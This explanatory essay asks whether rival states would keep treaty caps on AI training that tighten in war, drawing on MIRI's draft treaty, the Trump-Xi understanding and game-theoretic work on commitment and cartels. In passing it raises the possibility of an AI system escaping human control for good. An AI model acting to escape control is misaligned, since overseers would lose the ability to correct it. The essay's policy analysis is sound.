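# Would states keep AI limits that tighten in war?

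## What would an AI limit that tightens in war look like, and why propose one?

An AI limit that tightens in war is a treaty rule on artificial intelligence that becomes stricter when armed conflict breaks out between the parties. It builds on the more familiar idea of AI arms control, in which rival governments agree to hold back the most capable AI systems because those systems could endanger everyone, including the country that builds them. Ordinary AI arms control would set one ceiling for both peace and war, while a limit that tightens adds a lower ceiling for wartime. The difficulty is that a state at war has the most to gain from whatever the lower ceiling forbids.

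No treaty of this kind exists, so the idea is easiest to examine through an invented case.

### A running example

Suppose two rival powers that both build advanced AI agree to cap the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train a single AI system. If war breaks out between them, the cap falls to a tenth of its peacetime level and stays there until the fighting stops.

Training is the automated process that sets the billions of internal numbers on which an AI system's behaviour depends. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The example can take its figures from a detailed draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*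 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. That cap was already strict at the time, because training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations. If 10²⁴ is the peacetime cap in the example, the wartime cap is 10²³, or roughly a fortieth of what DeepSeek-R1 took.

Under the cap, both armies may keep using every model they trained before the war, but they give up training new ones.

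By signing, each power makes a commitment, or a promise about what it will do later. A commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to believe it, either because keeping it will still benefit the power that made it when the time comes or because breaking it will be impossible. Defection means breaking the agreement, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage. The temptation is what a power gains immediately by defecting while the other side complies.

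In the example, a power can breach the treaty when war breaks out just by keeping its training runs the same size as the day before. If its enemy obeys the treaty, that power is then training with ten times the enemy's computing power.

### Why make the rule stricter in war?

People propose AI limits that tighten in war because they worry that war could make governments rush. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that armies want AI for intelligence analysis, targeting advice, and command and control, and that such tools have already been used in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. A government that is losing a war, or fears it might, has strong reasons to train its next model sooner, skip safety tests that would delay it, and connect it to weapons and networks before anyone understands it well.

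That would be a bad time to skip tests. An AI system's behaviour comes from training, not from rules developers write by hand, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with certainty how a system will act in situations unlike those it trained on. War creates many such situations. Between nuclear-armed states, a system that misreads an enemy's movements could help turn a limited fight into a much larger one. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China's government acknowledged a similar risk, that military AI will deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Scher and colleagues have a worse outcome in mind, in which a system becomes capable enough to escape human control for good. If that is possible, a wartime rush would make it more likely too.

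How persuasive a government finds this argument depends on whether it worries more about its own AI going wrong or about the enemy's AI working well. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A government that believed this estimate might want the wartime cap whatever its enemy did. A government that thinks of AI as a weapon like any other will see the cap as a plan to disarm in the middle of a war.

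### Three things such a rule could limit

"Limits on AI" covers several quite different rules, and they would not be equally hard to tighten or to check.

One kind of limit would govern how armed forces use AI. The United States and China already have a small one, since their leaders affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A version that tightened might require a human to approve each operation in peacetime and each individual target in war. This would directly address battlefield error, but an adversary could hardly observe whether anyone was following the rule. Satellite images, for example, wouldn't show whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or just clicked through it.

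**A limit on the size of training runs** is the rule in the running example. It applies earlier, by restricting what a state can build. Frontier training leaves physical traces because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In the MIRI draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose that number so that an illegally large run on unmonitored chips would be too slow to be practical.

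If the cap drops to a tenth in wartime, a hidden violation takes a tenth of the time, unless the limit on unmonitored clusters drops as well. Sixteen H100s working at half their rated speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but under five months to reach 10²³. Lowering the cluster limit would mean inspecting many more, and much smaller, sites in the middle of a war.

**Research.** A cap on computing power slows progress only if engineers do not learn to do more with less, and historically they have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, researchers would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years, so the cap would hold back progress in a short war but not in a long one. A single invention could offset most of the wartime cut sooner, since the transformer, the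 design behind today's language models, is credited with a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across scattered sites, while leaving narrow uses such as medical diagnosis alone. A wartime version could ban more topics or halt the research altogether. Because inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips, checking compliance would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, but a government at war can keep those people at closed sites.

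### What treaties usually do about war

Arms control treaties normally let states leave under the pressure of war. The standard model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. A party may leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A major war is about the clearest case a government could cite, so the usual treaty lets states leave just when a limit that tightens in war would be strictest.

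The MIRI draft allows states to withdraw but makes withdrawal slow and difficult. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its drafters hope it will last, possibly for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. A party may withdraw over "extraordinary events", but it must give 12 months' notice. MIRI's *Summary* explains that during that year the treaty's governing bodies may take steps, including removing the departing state's AI chips, to ensure that it cannot pursue superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. A state would therefore have no lawful way to leave with its hardware and join a race to build superintelligence. An article on "protective actions" also permits attacks on a violator's AI hardware as a last resort.

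None of the draft's fifteen articles, as MIRI summarizes them, sets a separate rule for war between the parties. The cap is meant to stay where it is. Raising it permanently would require the consent of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so neither could lawfully relax the limit alone because it had gone to war.

The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately in a war if inaction would pose a security risk. But the cut would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and each member has a veto. In a war between the two founding members, either one could therefore use its veto to end an emergency cut after thirty days.

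The limit could also tighten without anyone planning it. Under the draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to keep working in an American data centre during a war with China. If they went home, or stayed and refused to sign, the largest lawful run in either country would fall a hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP, apart from any existing exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Taken literally, the draft therefore contains a wartime limit ten times stricter than the one in the running example. Scher and colleagues do not present it as a wartime limit, and it seems more likely to be a side effect of peacetime inspection rules than a deliberate choice about war.

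All of this is on paper. Scher and colleagues say themselves that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Governments have promised far less. The nearest real commitment dates from 19 November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

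Bessent said at one point that humans were to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that the rule covered only "major" actions. The broader version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start a campaign. He also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

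In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the meeting, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Because the Xinhua report does not mention military decisions, the military part of the understanding rests on an American official's word, which is weaker evidence than a signed text.

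The Shenzhen understanding had precedents. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had already left the decision to use them to humans, and Bessent's version of the understanding would extend that principle to conventional war. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Writing shortly before Shenzhen, Lonergan judged that the September measures were not arms control because they included no verification or enforcement. She preferred to treat them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Based on what is public so far, the Shenzhen understanding belongs in the same category.

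Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* nine days after the meeting. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or said whether the human must choose the action, approve it, or only be able to stop it. Nobody has said whether the rule covers cyberattacks and missile defences that fire automatically. Bessent mentioned further safeguards, but they remain unnamed. Neither government has a known way to check on the other, and neither has said what would follow a breach.

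The understanding covers only military use. It leaves both countries free to train models of any size and to research whatever they like, and its terms are the same in peace and in war. Like the running example, though, it would be tested mainly in war. As long as the two powers are at peace, neither is launching major operations against the other, so the promise barely restricts them.

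## Why does a promise that suits a state in peace stop suiting it in war?

A government can sincerely sign a wartime cap on AI training and still have good reason to break it when war comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. The classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. The paper is mainly about inflation and taxes, but its simplest example is a flood plain.

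Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the government would have nothing to protect. But once houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People can foresee this, so they build on the plain.

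In this example the government's goals stay the same throughout, and everyone understands everyone else. Kydland and Prescott say their case for binding policymakers does not assume that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls the result surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, whose interests don't conflict.

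The formal version has two periods. A planner who could commit in advance would choose the second period's policy by considering both its effects in that period and how expecting it changes people's behaviour in the first. A planner who chooses afresh in the second period ignores the effect on first-period behaviour, because nothing can change that behaviour now. The two choices agree only if the later policy had no influence on earlier behaviour, or if that influence did not matter.

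### The same problem with a wartime cap

The wartime cap can be put in similar terms with invented numbers. When the two powers sign, each assigns a value of 6 to a war in which both keep the cap and 2 to a war in which both race. Once war comes, a power that breaks the cap while its enemy keeps it gets 9, and the enemy gets 0.

When signing the treaty, each government in effect chooses for both sides, because neither will sign unless the other does. It gets 6 if both keep the cap and 2 if both race, so it signs. In the war it chooses only for itself. If the enemy is keeping the cap, it gets 9 by breaking the cap and 6 by keeping it. If the enemy is already racing, it gets 2 by breaking the cap and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the cap is better in both cases, so both powers break it and get 2 each. A government that saw this coming would value the treaty at 2 from the start, the same as having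 no treaty.

This analysis covers a single decision, with no later rounds in which the enemy could retaliate. It also assumes that both governments worry enough about their own AI to strongly prefer mutual restraint to a race in wartime.

### Binding oneself in advance

People who expect to choose badly later can take the choice away from themselves in advance. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas. The social theorist Jon Elster uses this as his model case of what he calls precommitment. The plan works because Ulysses knows beforehand how he will change, and because his crew have wax in their ears and cannot hear the song. Elster also discusses Seneca's story about Julius Caesar, who found letters written to his defeated rival Pompey and burned them, so that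 he still had the power to punish the writers but no longer knew who they were.

*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982), by an economist who had worked for years on bargaining and arms control, examines how ordinary people try to govern their own later behaviour. Someone giving up smoking may ask a friend to refuse him a cigarette however hard he begs. When he does beg, the friend has two contradictory requests from the same person and must decide which one counts. The law is little help here, since a person can release himself from a promise made only to himself.

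States can do somewhat better because they have constitutions. Before 1914, Sweden's parliament could change the country's gold standard laws only by passing the same change twice, with an election in between (Bordo and Kydland, 1992, *The Gold Standard as a Rule*). Kydland and Prescott suggest that a workers' majority might even choose a constitution that bars it from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists who feel safe will save more, which will raise wages.

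Elster later doubted that the Ulysses story fits politics well, since the people who write a constitution mostly bind others. His doubt seems right for a wartime AI cap, because the president who signs it may well have left office before the war, and the generals who would have to follow it may never have wanted it.

### Why a government might change its mind

War can change a government's choice about whether to keep a promise by changing what it stands to gain or lose, what it values, or what it knows. A remedy for one of these changes may do nothing about the others.

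The numbers above show a case of **new payoffs**. The government's aims have not changed, but the war has raised what it would gain from a breach. The obvious remedy is a penalty. If a breach is worth 9 and compliance is worth 6, a penalty above 3 would deter the breach, provided it was certain to be imposed. If the war turned desperate and a breach became worth 20, the penalty would have to exceed 14, and no state could be sure when signing that the penalty was high enough. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a version of this the power shift problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Part of the difficulty is that a penalty that looks heavy today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger.

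**New preferences** are harder to plan for. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They point out that standard models of how states signal their intentions assume that a government's preferences, or "type", stay fixed, so a signal that would be believable in those models can fail in practice. The officials who decide can be replaced, and those who stay can come to want different things. War makes both changes more likely. A cabinet that signed because it feared runaway AI could give way to one elected to win the war, and a penalty chosen to deter the first cabinet might do little to deter the second.

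A government that gets **new information** may be right to change its mind. It might learn that models above the cap are much safer than anyone thought in peacetime, or that the enemy has been hiding a large cluster of chips. But a government that has learned nothing new has every reason to claim that it has. Bordo and Kydland describe the same problem with coins. Countries that used both gold and silver had to fix a ratio between the two metals, and could find out later that they had picked a poor one. Changing the ratio did little harm if the public accepted that reason, but if people suspected an excuse, they began to expect more such changes. A government that announced in the middle of a war that the AI cap had turned out to be unnecessary would face much more suspicion than one that changed the ratio between its coins.

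### One state's problem and two states' problem

A bargain between states can also fail without any government changing its mind. In the cases that the political scientist James Fearon analysed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), each state's motives are fixed and the other side knows them perfectly. The states can still fail to keep a bargain that both prefer to fighting, because no authority stands above them to enforce it.

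Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight in the open. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of a long future together does not help, because a man shot in the back cannot retaliate.

Suppose a state would win a war 70% of the time if it attacked first but only 40% of the time if it waited, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting. That state would need at least 60% of the stake (70 minus 10) to refrain from attacking. Its rival, which would win 60% of the time by going first, would need at least 50%. Those shares add up to 110%, so no division keeps both of them peaceful. Fearon doubts that real cases are often this extreme. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the value of striking first,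 he does not find them reasoning that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that a large advantage to moving first leaves less room for agreement and makes other disputes harder to settle.

Even if a state removes its own temptation to break the cap in war, its enemy may still break it. Suppose one power passes domestic laws so strict that a wartime breach would be worth only 5 to it, instead of 9. It would then keep the cap as long as its enemy did, because mutual restraint is worth 6. But the enemy has passed no such laws and still gets 9 from cheating, so it cheats and the first power gets 0. In this example, binding itself helps a state only if its enemy is bound too and each side can see that the other is really bound.

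### When the balance of power is moving

A promise becomes even harder to believe when the side making it is growing stronger. Fearon analysed this case, and Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism underlies several causes of war that seem different.

Two states are dividing something worth 100 a year. They value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's (the discount factor), so 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 today. If they fight this year, the declining state has a 60% chance of winning everything. If they fight in any later year, its chance is only 30%. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10 a year from then on.

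If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 a year minus the 10 it loses to fighting, which is 50 a year, or 500 in all. The rising state can expect 40 minus 10, which is 30 a year, or 300 in all. Together they would get 800, so war would waste 200 of the 1,000 available, and both should prefer some peaceful divisions to war. For example, 55 a year for the declining state and 45 for the rising one would give them 550 and 450 in all, more than either would get by fighting.

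The deal fails in the second year. By then the rising state could get 60 a year by going to war (70 less 10), so it will not settle for 45. The declining state could get only 20 a year by fighting (30 less 10), so it would have to accept an offer of 20. Both sides know this at the outset. The rising state can offer at most the entire 100 in the first year, and after that the declining state should expect 20 a year. Those later payments will be worth 200 at the start of the second year, which is 180 now (0.9 times 200), so the best offer is worth 280. Fighting now is worth 500, so the declining state fights.

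The figure of 280 rests on Fearon's assumption that the rising state will later take everything peace saves. Powell uses a more generous limit, in which the rising state might keep only what it could win by fighting and leave its rival the rest. That raises the best believable offer to 460, still less than 500. His general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what peace would save. In this example, the shift is worth 240 and peace saves 200.

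The choice between the two assumptions matters much more when the shift is smaller. The declining state would fight if its later chance of winning fell below about 54% under Fearon's assumption, or below about 34% under Powell's. The argument is therefore most secure for large and sudden shifts, which are also the kind people fear from an AI breakout.

A cap on training would prevent the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since this may keep its rival from attacking. But the cap reassures the rival only if the rising state cannot drop it later. During a war, a state that expected its enemy's secret training runs to turn the fighting in the enemy's favor next year would have a reason to break the cap now, while it was still ahead.

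Better information would not necessarily fix this. In Powell's model, states know everything about each other and still fight. He interprets the approach of the Second World War similarly, arguing that British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they became more certain of what he wanted. Even if inspectors reported accurately on every AI model an enemy had trained, its rival would still have to guess what the enemy would do once it was stronger.

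Historical support for the theory is suggestive but not conclusive. Fearon argues that before 1914 Russia might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, but that nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger. He does not think Austria's fear of a stronger Russia caused the war by itself, however. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing theories of commitment problems are incomplete because they do not explain how fighting resolves the problem that started it. This is a serious gap in a theory of war, but it weakens the narrower point, that a promise from a rising power is hard to believe, less.

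### A rule that lapses in war

Governments have had more success with the opposite design, in which a strict peacetime rule loosens when war breaks out. Under the gold standard, a government fixed the price of gold in its currency and exchanged notes for gold at that price. This stopped it from printing money to pay its debts. Bordo and Kydland argue that the leading countries treated the standard as a contingent rule, one with an exception that everybody understood in advance. In a major war, a government could suspend gold payments and print money, provided it returned to gold at the old price after the emergency.

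Britain suspended gold payments in 1797, during the wars with France, and resumed them in 1821. It left gold again in 1914 and returned at the old price in 1925. The United States suspended gold payments in 1862, during its Civil War, and resumed them in January 1879. Each return was unpopular because it meant years of falling prices, and the American law that set the date for resuming passed Congress by a single vote.

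The exception helped states borrow in wartime, because lenders who expected to be repaid in gold after the war would lend during it on better terms. Part of the reward for keeping the promise was therefore being able to finance the next war. Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain's return to gold in 1821 may have helped it borrow as heavily as it did after 1914.

States have a mixed record of returning to gold after war. Britain's war with France ended in 1815, but the Bank of England repeatedly had the return to gold delayed, and Bordo and Kydland count those delays as lapses from the rule. France went back to gold in 1928 at a small fraction of the franc's old value, and Italy followed the rule less than half the time. The public did not take repayment for granted either. Antipa (2016) found that the price of gold in paper pounds between 1797 and 1821 moved with people's expectations about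 how the government would deal with its war debts.

An AI cap that lapsed in war would be easier to keep than one that tightened, because governments wouldn't have to comply when they were most tempted to cheat. But it would also permit the wartime rush that the tighter cap is meant to prevent. Restoring the cap after the war would also achieve less than restoring the gold standard did. A government could undo much of its wartime printing by shrinking the money supply, however painfully, but an AI model trained during the war would still exist when the cap returned, and its developers would still know what they had learned from building it.

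The two promises also have different audiences. The wartime AI cap is a promise to the enemy, whereas Bordo and Kydland see the gold standard mainly as a commitment at home, to the people who held a government's notes and bonds. Those people could tolerate the suspension because they wanted their own side to get through the war.

### What if the rule is wrong in an emergency?

The gold standard's exception addressed the general objection that rules written in peacetime may turn out badly in a war nobody foresaw. An army might need a new model to defend hospitals and power stations against a kind of cyberattack that did not exist when states signed the agreement. Keeping the cap would then lead to deaths, and breaking it for that one purpose might weaken it for every other.

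Economists treat this as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility, which Kenneth Rogoff studied in central banks. A society can make its promise of low inflation more believable by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But that banker will also do less to help when a real shock hits the economy, so the society should not appoint someone who cares only about inflation.

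The numbers used earlier can roughly illustrate this trade-off. If the cap suits the war, keeping it gives each side 6 instead of 2, a gain of 4. Suppose that in a war the drafters misjudged, keeping it leaves each side 12 worse off than racing would. A cap that nobody could escape would be worth having only if it suited at least three wars in four. If the loss from a bad fit were only 4, the cap would need to suit just half. Nobody has fought a war under such a cap, so there is no good way to estimate either the loss or the odds.

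The usual argument for holding states to their limits in war is that judgment is least reliable in an emergency. Leaders in a losing war are frightened and short of time, and they hear mostly from people whose job is to win it, so they should be bound in advance, as Ulysses was before he heard the Sirens. This has some force, but it is separate from Kydland and Prescott's argument, which assumes that policymakers judge perfectly well. It is also weakened by the fact that wartime leaders know things about the war that the treaty's drafters could not have known. Ulysses knew exactly what the Sirens would do to him, but governments drafting an AI treaty have no comparable knowledge of a future war.

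Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were slow to change and simple enough that everyone could see a violation. They suggested, for example, that new economic rules take effect only after a two-year delay. But they wanted change to be difficult "in all but emergency situations", so even the classic argument for binding governments allows an exception in the circumstances where a wartime AI cap is supposed to hold.

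In Bordo and Kydland's account, an ideal rule would contain many exceptions, but each one makes the rule harder to follow and gives the public more reason to doubt that the government means to obey it. They suggest that a practical rule may allow only for the most important contingency, which for the gold standard was war. A cap that tightens in war would need a different contingency, one that an enemy could recognise from outside during the fighting.

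## Can an agreement that enforces itself be strictest when cheating pays most?

In the earlier example, both powers broke the wartime cap because each made a single choice and never had to deal with the other again. Real rivals usually face each other repeatedly, so a power that cheats this year may find that its enemy has stopped complying by next year. An agreement is called self-enforcing when no court upholds it and each party complies only because it expects to lose more from the agreement's collapse than it would gain by cheating.

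Suppose that restraint by both sides is worth L more to a power each year than an open race, and that its discount factor is δ. If cheating ends the restraint for good, the power loses δL next year, δ²L the year after, and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). If T is the temptation, the power complies as long as

T ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

War raises what a power can gain by cheating. A limit that tightens in war raises that gain further, because the more each power has to give up, the more it could gain by secretly keeping it. The benefits a power would lose by cheating come in later years, and they may not rise at all.

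### Why cartels relax in a boom

Cartels face the same problem. A cartel is a group of firms that keep prices high by agreeing not to undercut each other. No court will enforce such a deal, so it has to enforce itself. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, worked out what a cartel should do when demand rises and falls. The paper was published in a journal in 1986 and became a standard reference.

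In their simplest case, N firms make the same product at the same constant cost. At the start of each period every firm sees how strong demand is, and then they all set their prices at once. If they all charge the price that earns the group the most, each makes a profit of Π. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market and makes about NΠ, so cheating gains it (N − 1)Π. The other firms respond by selling at cost from then on, which leaves nobody any profit. If K is the value today of the future profits that the cheat gives up, the high price survives only if

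(N − 1)Π ≤ K.

Strong demand raises Π, and with it the gain from cheating. It does not change K, because Rotemberg and Saloner assume that demand in each period is independent of demand in the last, so the firms cannot use a boom to predict future demand. The cartel therefore cannot hold its best price when demand is above a certain level.

Suppose there are three firms and K is 20. In an ordinary year each firm earns 6 at the cartel price, so a cheat would gain 12, which is less than K, and nobody cheats. In a boom each could earn 15, but a cheat would gain 30. The cartel can survive by lowering its price until each firm earns only 10, since a cheat would then gain exactly 20. Above the cutoff, the firms must hold each firm's profit to K/(N − 1), and the stronger the boom, the further the price must fall.

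The firms also know that they will have to relax their restraint again in later booms, which lowers the future profits that make up K. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore solve for K and the cutoff together. In equilibrium the cartel never collapses, because it always relaxes just enough to keep its members from cheating.

They also consider a cruder cartel whose members can only collude fully or compete fully. That cartel breaks down in every strong boom. Because its members expect these breakdowns, they have less future profit to protect, so the cartel holds at fewer levels of demand than the flexible one. A treaty with a single wartime cap and no fallback would resemble the cruder cartel.

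In the model, two firms can sustain an agreement more easily than a larger group can, which is encouraging for an agreement between two AI powers. With more firms, a cheat can take more from the others, and each firm's share of future profits is smaller. But the model's main lesson counts against a cap that tightens in war. A treaty drafter who copied the cartel would loosen the cap when the temptation to cheat was greatest, much as governments suspended the gold standard in major wars.

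### Do real agreements behave this way?

Rotemberg and Saloner's own evidence includes a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years of the period in which the railroads shipped the most. In 1881 and 1885, the straits that ships used had also stayed closed longest, which left shippers more dependent on rail. Rotemberg and Saloner also point to American carmakers, who seem to have priced competitively in 1955, when output jumped by 45%, and collusively in the slower years before and after. These cases fit the theory, but they cover few years, and price wars fit the crude cartel better than the flexible one.

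A larger test gave a weaker result. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen's *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* (1986) studied 57 concentrated American industries from 1958 to 1981. In the 39 with high profit margins, which were the most likely to be colluding, a rise of ten percentage points in the use of the country's manufacturing capacity lowered the yearly rate of price increase by about 1.3 points. In the low-margin industries, the same rise in capacity use raised the rate by about 1 point, though that estimate was imprecise. Prices in the high-margin group moved in the direction Rotemberg and Saloner predict, but the movements in both groups were small.

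There was little sign of outright price wars. In the paper's illustration, a full breakdown of collusion could cut prices by about 40%, but prices fell by more than 20% in a year, relative to manufacturing as a whole, in only two of the high-margin industries. Margins in the 57 industries were closer to what firms would earn without collusion than to a monopoly's, so many of the industries may have had no cartel to relax. Domowitz and colleagues add that yearly figures would miss short price wars and that slow price adjustment could explain part of the pattern.

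Trade agreements are a closer parallel, since the parties are governments. In *A Theory of Managed Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (1988) applied the cartel logic to two countries that could each profit by taxing trade, because a tariff shifts part of its cost onto foreigners. When trade surges, a tariff collects more from the other country, so imposing one becomes more tempting. Past a certain volume of trade, the threat of a lasting tariff war is no longer enough to sustain free trade. The two countries then do best by letting tariffs rise somewhat until the surge ends, because higher tariffs reduce the trade left to tax and so allow the agreement to hold.

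Bagwell and Staiger saw this safety valve in the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, whose safeguard clauses let countries raise protection after unforeseen developments. Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, tested the idea on tariffs that the United States imposed on 49 countries between 1997 and 2006 under such exceptions. When recent growth in imports from a country was one standard deviation higher, the chance of an antidumping tariff, an extra duty on goods sold at unfairly low prices, was 35% higher. As the model also predicted, the tariffs were rarer for products whose imports had always varied widely. Both results held after they controlled for domestic influences such as employment in the affected industries.

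There is fair evidence that governments include ways to relax the terms of agreements they want to keep, and that they use them when the model predicts they will. But all of it comes from commerce, where a government that loses out one year still exists the next.

### The sums for an AI treaty

In a new example with invented numbers, restraint by both AI powers is worth 2 a year to each, and the discount factor is 0.8. If the treaty collapsed, each power would lose 8 (0.8 times 2, divided by 0.2). In peacetime, a secret breach would gain a power 4, only half that loss, so both comply. In war, breaching the stricter cap would gain 12, which is more than the loss, so both break it.

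If the temptation rises in proportion to how strict the limit is, the powers could keep a limit two-thirds as strict as the wartime one, which would bring the temptation down to 8. Whether that is still tighter than the peacetime cap depends on how much of the rise in temptation comes from war itself. If war would raise the temptation from 4 to 6 with the peacetime cap unchanged, the treaty could tighten a little before the temptation reached 8. If war alone would raise it to 10, the powers could not keep even the peacetime cap and would have to loosen it, as the cartel does.

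This calculation holds the future loss fixed at 8. If both powers expected to keep only part of the limit in every later war too, the treaty would be worth less to them from the start, so they could keep an even smaller share of the limit.

War can also make a government care less about later years. A cabinet that might lose the war, or lose office over it, has less reason to protect a treaty that would benefit its successors. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the loss from the treaty's collapse is only 2, and the powers can keep a sixth of the wartime limit. They could not keep the peacetime limit either, because the temptation to break it was 4 even in peacetime.

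The limit holds up better if war makes restraint more valuable. If restraint is worth 3 a year and the discount factor stays at 0.8, a state would lose 12 if the agreement collapsed. That equals what it would gain by cheating, so the full wartime limit just holds.

### When a stricter limit could hold

A limit can therefore tighten in war and still enforce itself, but only if war also makes the collapse of restraint more harmful. If the peacetime limit is already as strict as the parties will bear, the harm from a mutual wartime race must grow at least as fast as the temptation to cheat. If the peacetime limit is looser, the harm can grow more slowly. In the example, the temptation triples from 4 to 12, but the loss needs to grow only by half, from 8 to 12, because in peacetime it was already twice the temptation. The requirement rises steeply when the parties give less weight to the future.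 At a discount factor of 0.5, restraint would have to be worth 12 a year, six times its peacetime value.

Both sides lose money and lives in a race in ordinary weapons, but it is hard to see why those losses would reliably outgrow the gains from winning a war. A race in AI could differ if it created a shared danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

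When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm wants to change its strategy on its own, but lasting restraint is not. The reverse is true when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour restraint. The model is about profit-seeking firms in peacetime, though Fudenberg and Koh think it may apply to competition between the United States and China.

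In their model the danger comes from the most advanced system, whoever owns it, so a firm that races alone is exposed to the disaster it risks. In war, a shared danger like this would make breaking the cap less tempting as well as making the treaty's collapse more harmful. Suppose a state gains 12 by breaking the cap in war but runs a one in ten chance of an accident in which it would lose 40. The breach is then worth only 8 on average, which the original treaty can deter even if later cooperation becomes no more valuable.

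Two other analyses of AI agreements depend on the same quantity. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest if losing control would do enough harm. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) weighs the first defector's head start against the greater chance of catastrophe once the race resumes. Those catastrophes include a destructive war between great powers, but once such a war has begun, fear of causing it can no longer deter defection. The remaining deterrent is mostly fear of misuse and of losing control.

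Both governments would also have to keep believing in the danger during the war. If one came to think the risk had been exaggerated, its temptation to cheat would go back to 12, and its rival's fear would not stop it. The case for a self-enforcing limit that tightens is therefore much stronger for systems that both governments think might escape control than for better targeting software.

### Short wars and long ones

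Rotemberg and Saloner assume that a boom does not help predict demand in the next period. This assumption fits war badly, because a country at war this year is quite likely to be at war next year. They acknowledge that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those profits might be enough to stop them from cheating.

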